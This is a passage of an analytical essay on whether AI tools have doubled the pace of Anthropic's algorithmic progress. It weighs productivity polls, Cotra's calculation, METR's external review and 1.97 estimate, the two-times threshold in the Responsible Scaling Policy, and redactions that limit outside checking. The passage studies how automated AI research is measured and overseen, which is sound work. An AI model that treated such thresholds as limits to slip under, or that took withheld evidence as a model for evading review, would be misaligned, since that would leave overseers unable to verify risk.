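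Algorithmic progress depends on researchers' work and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, the pace of progress grows with the square root of the pace of work, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive.

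The agreement between ten and 12 is striking but not strong confirmation, because METR considered the polls very weak evidence and the calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, which is what it would need to show. The calculation is more useful for checking whether a smaller effect on research could explain the doubling. If AI made researchers only twice as productive, the same model would predict about 40% more algorithmic progress and much less than a doubling overall. Someone who doubts a tenfold effect on research therefore has a reason to look for other causes of the bend, or to suspect the measurement.

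The exact ratio matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold at two. The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below two. The baselines also differ. The fastest sustained rate may be higher than the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which would lower the ratio. Cotra nevertheless reads the assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

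Anthropic's public statements have been lower than its private estimates. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of this statement gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a rule that depends on that difference needs a margin.

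Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning about causes. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can therefore examine the AECI result best, but METR's confidence about AI's role depends largely on the other evidence.

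ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and help others go faster. That is a reasonable ground for withholding training methods but a weaker one for withholding dated scores, and OpenAI has published its perplexity figures despite similar concerns. McCandlish says that Anthropic will release its own analysis of the pace. If that analysis included the AECI score and training date of every model since 2024, other researchers could repeat the fit with different breakpoints, with a jump at Mythos Preview, and without Model 4.
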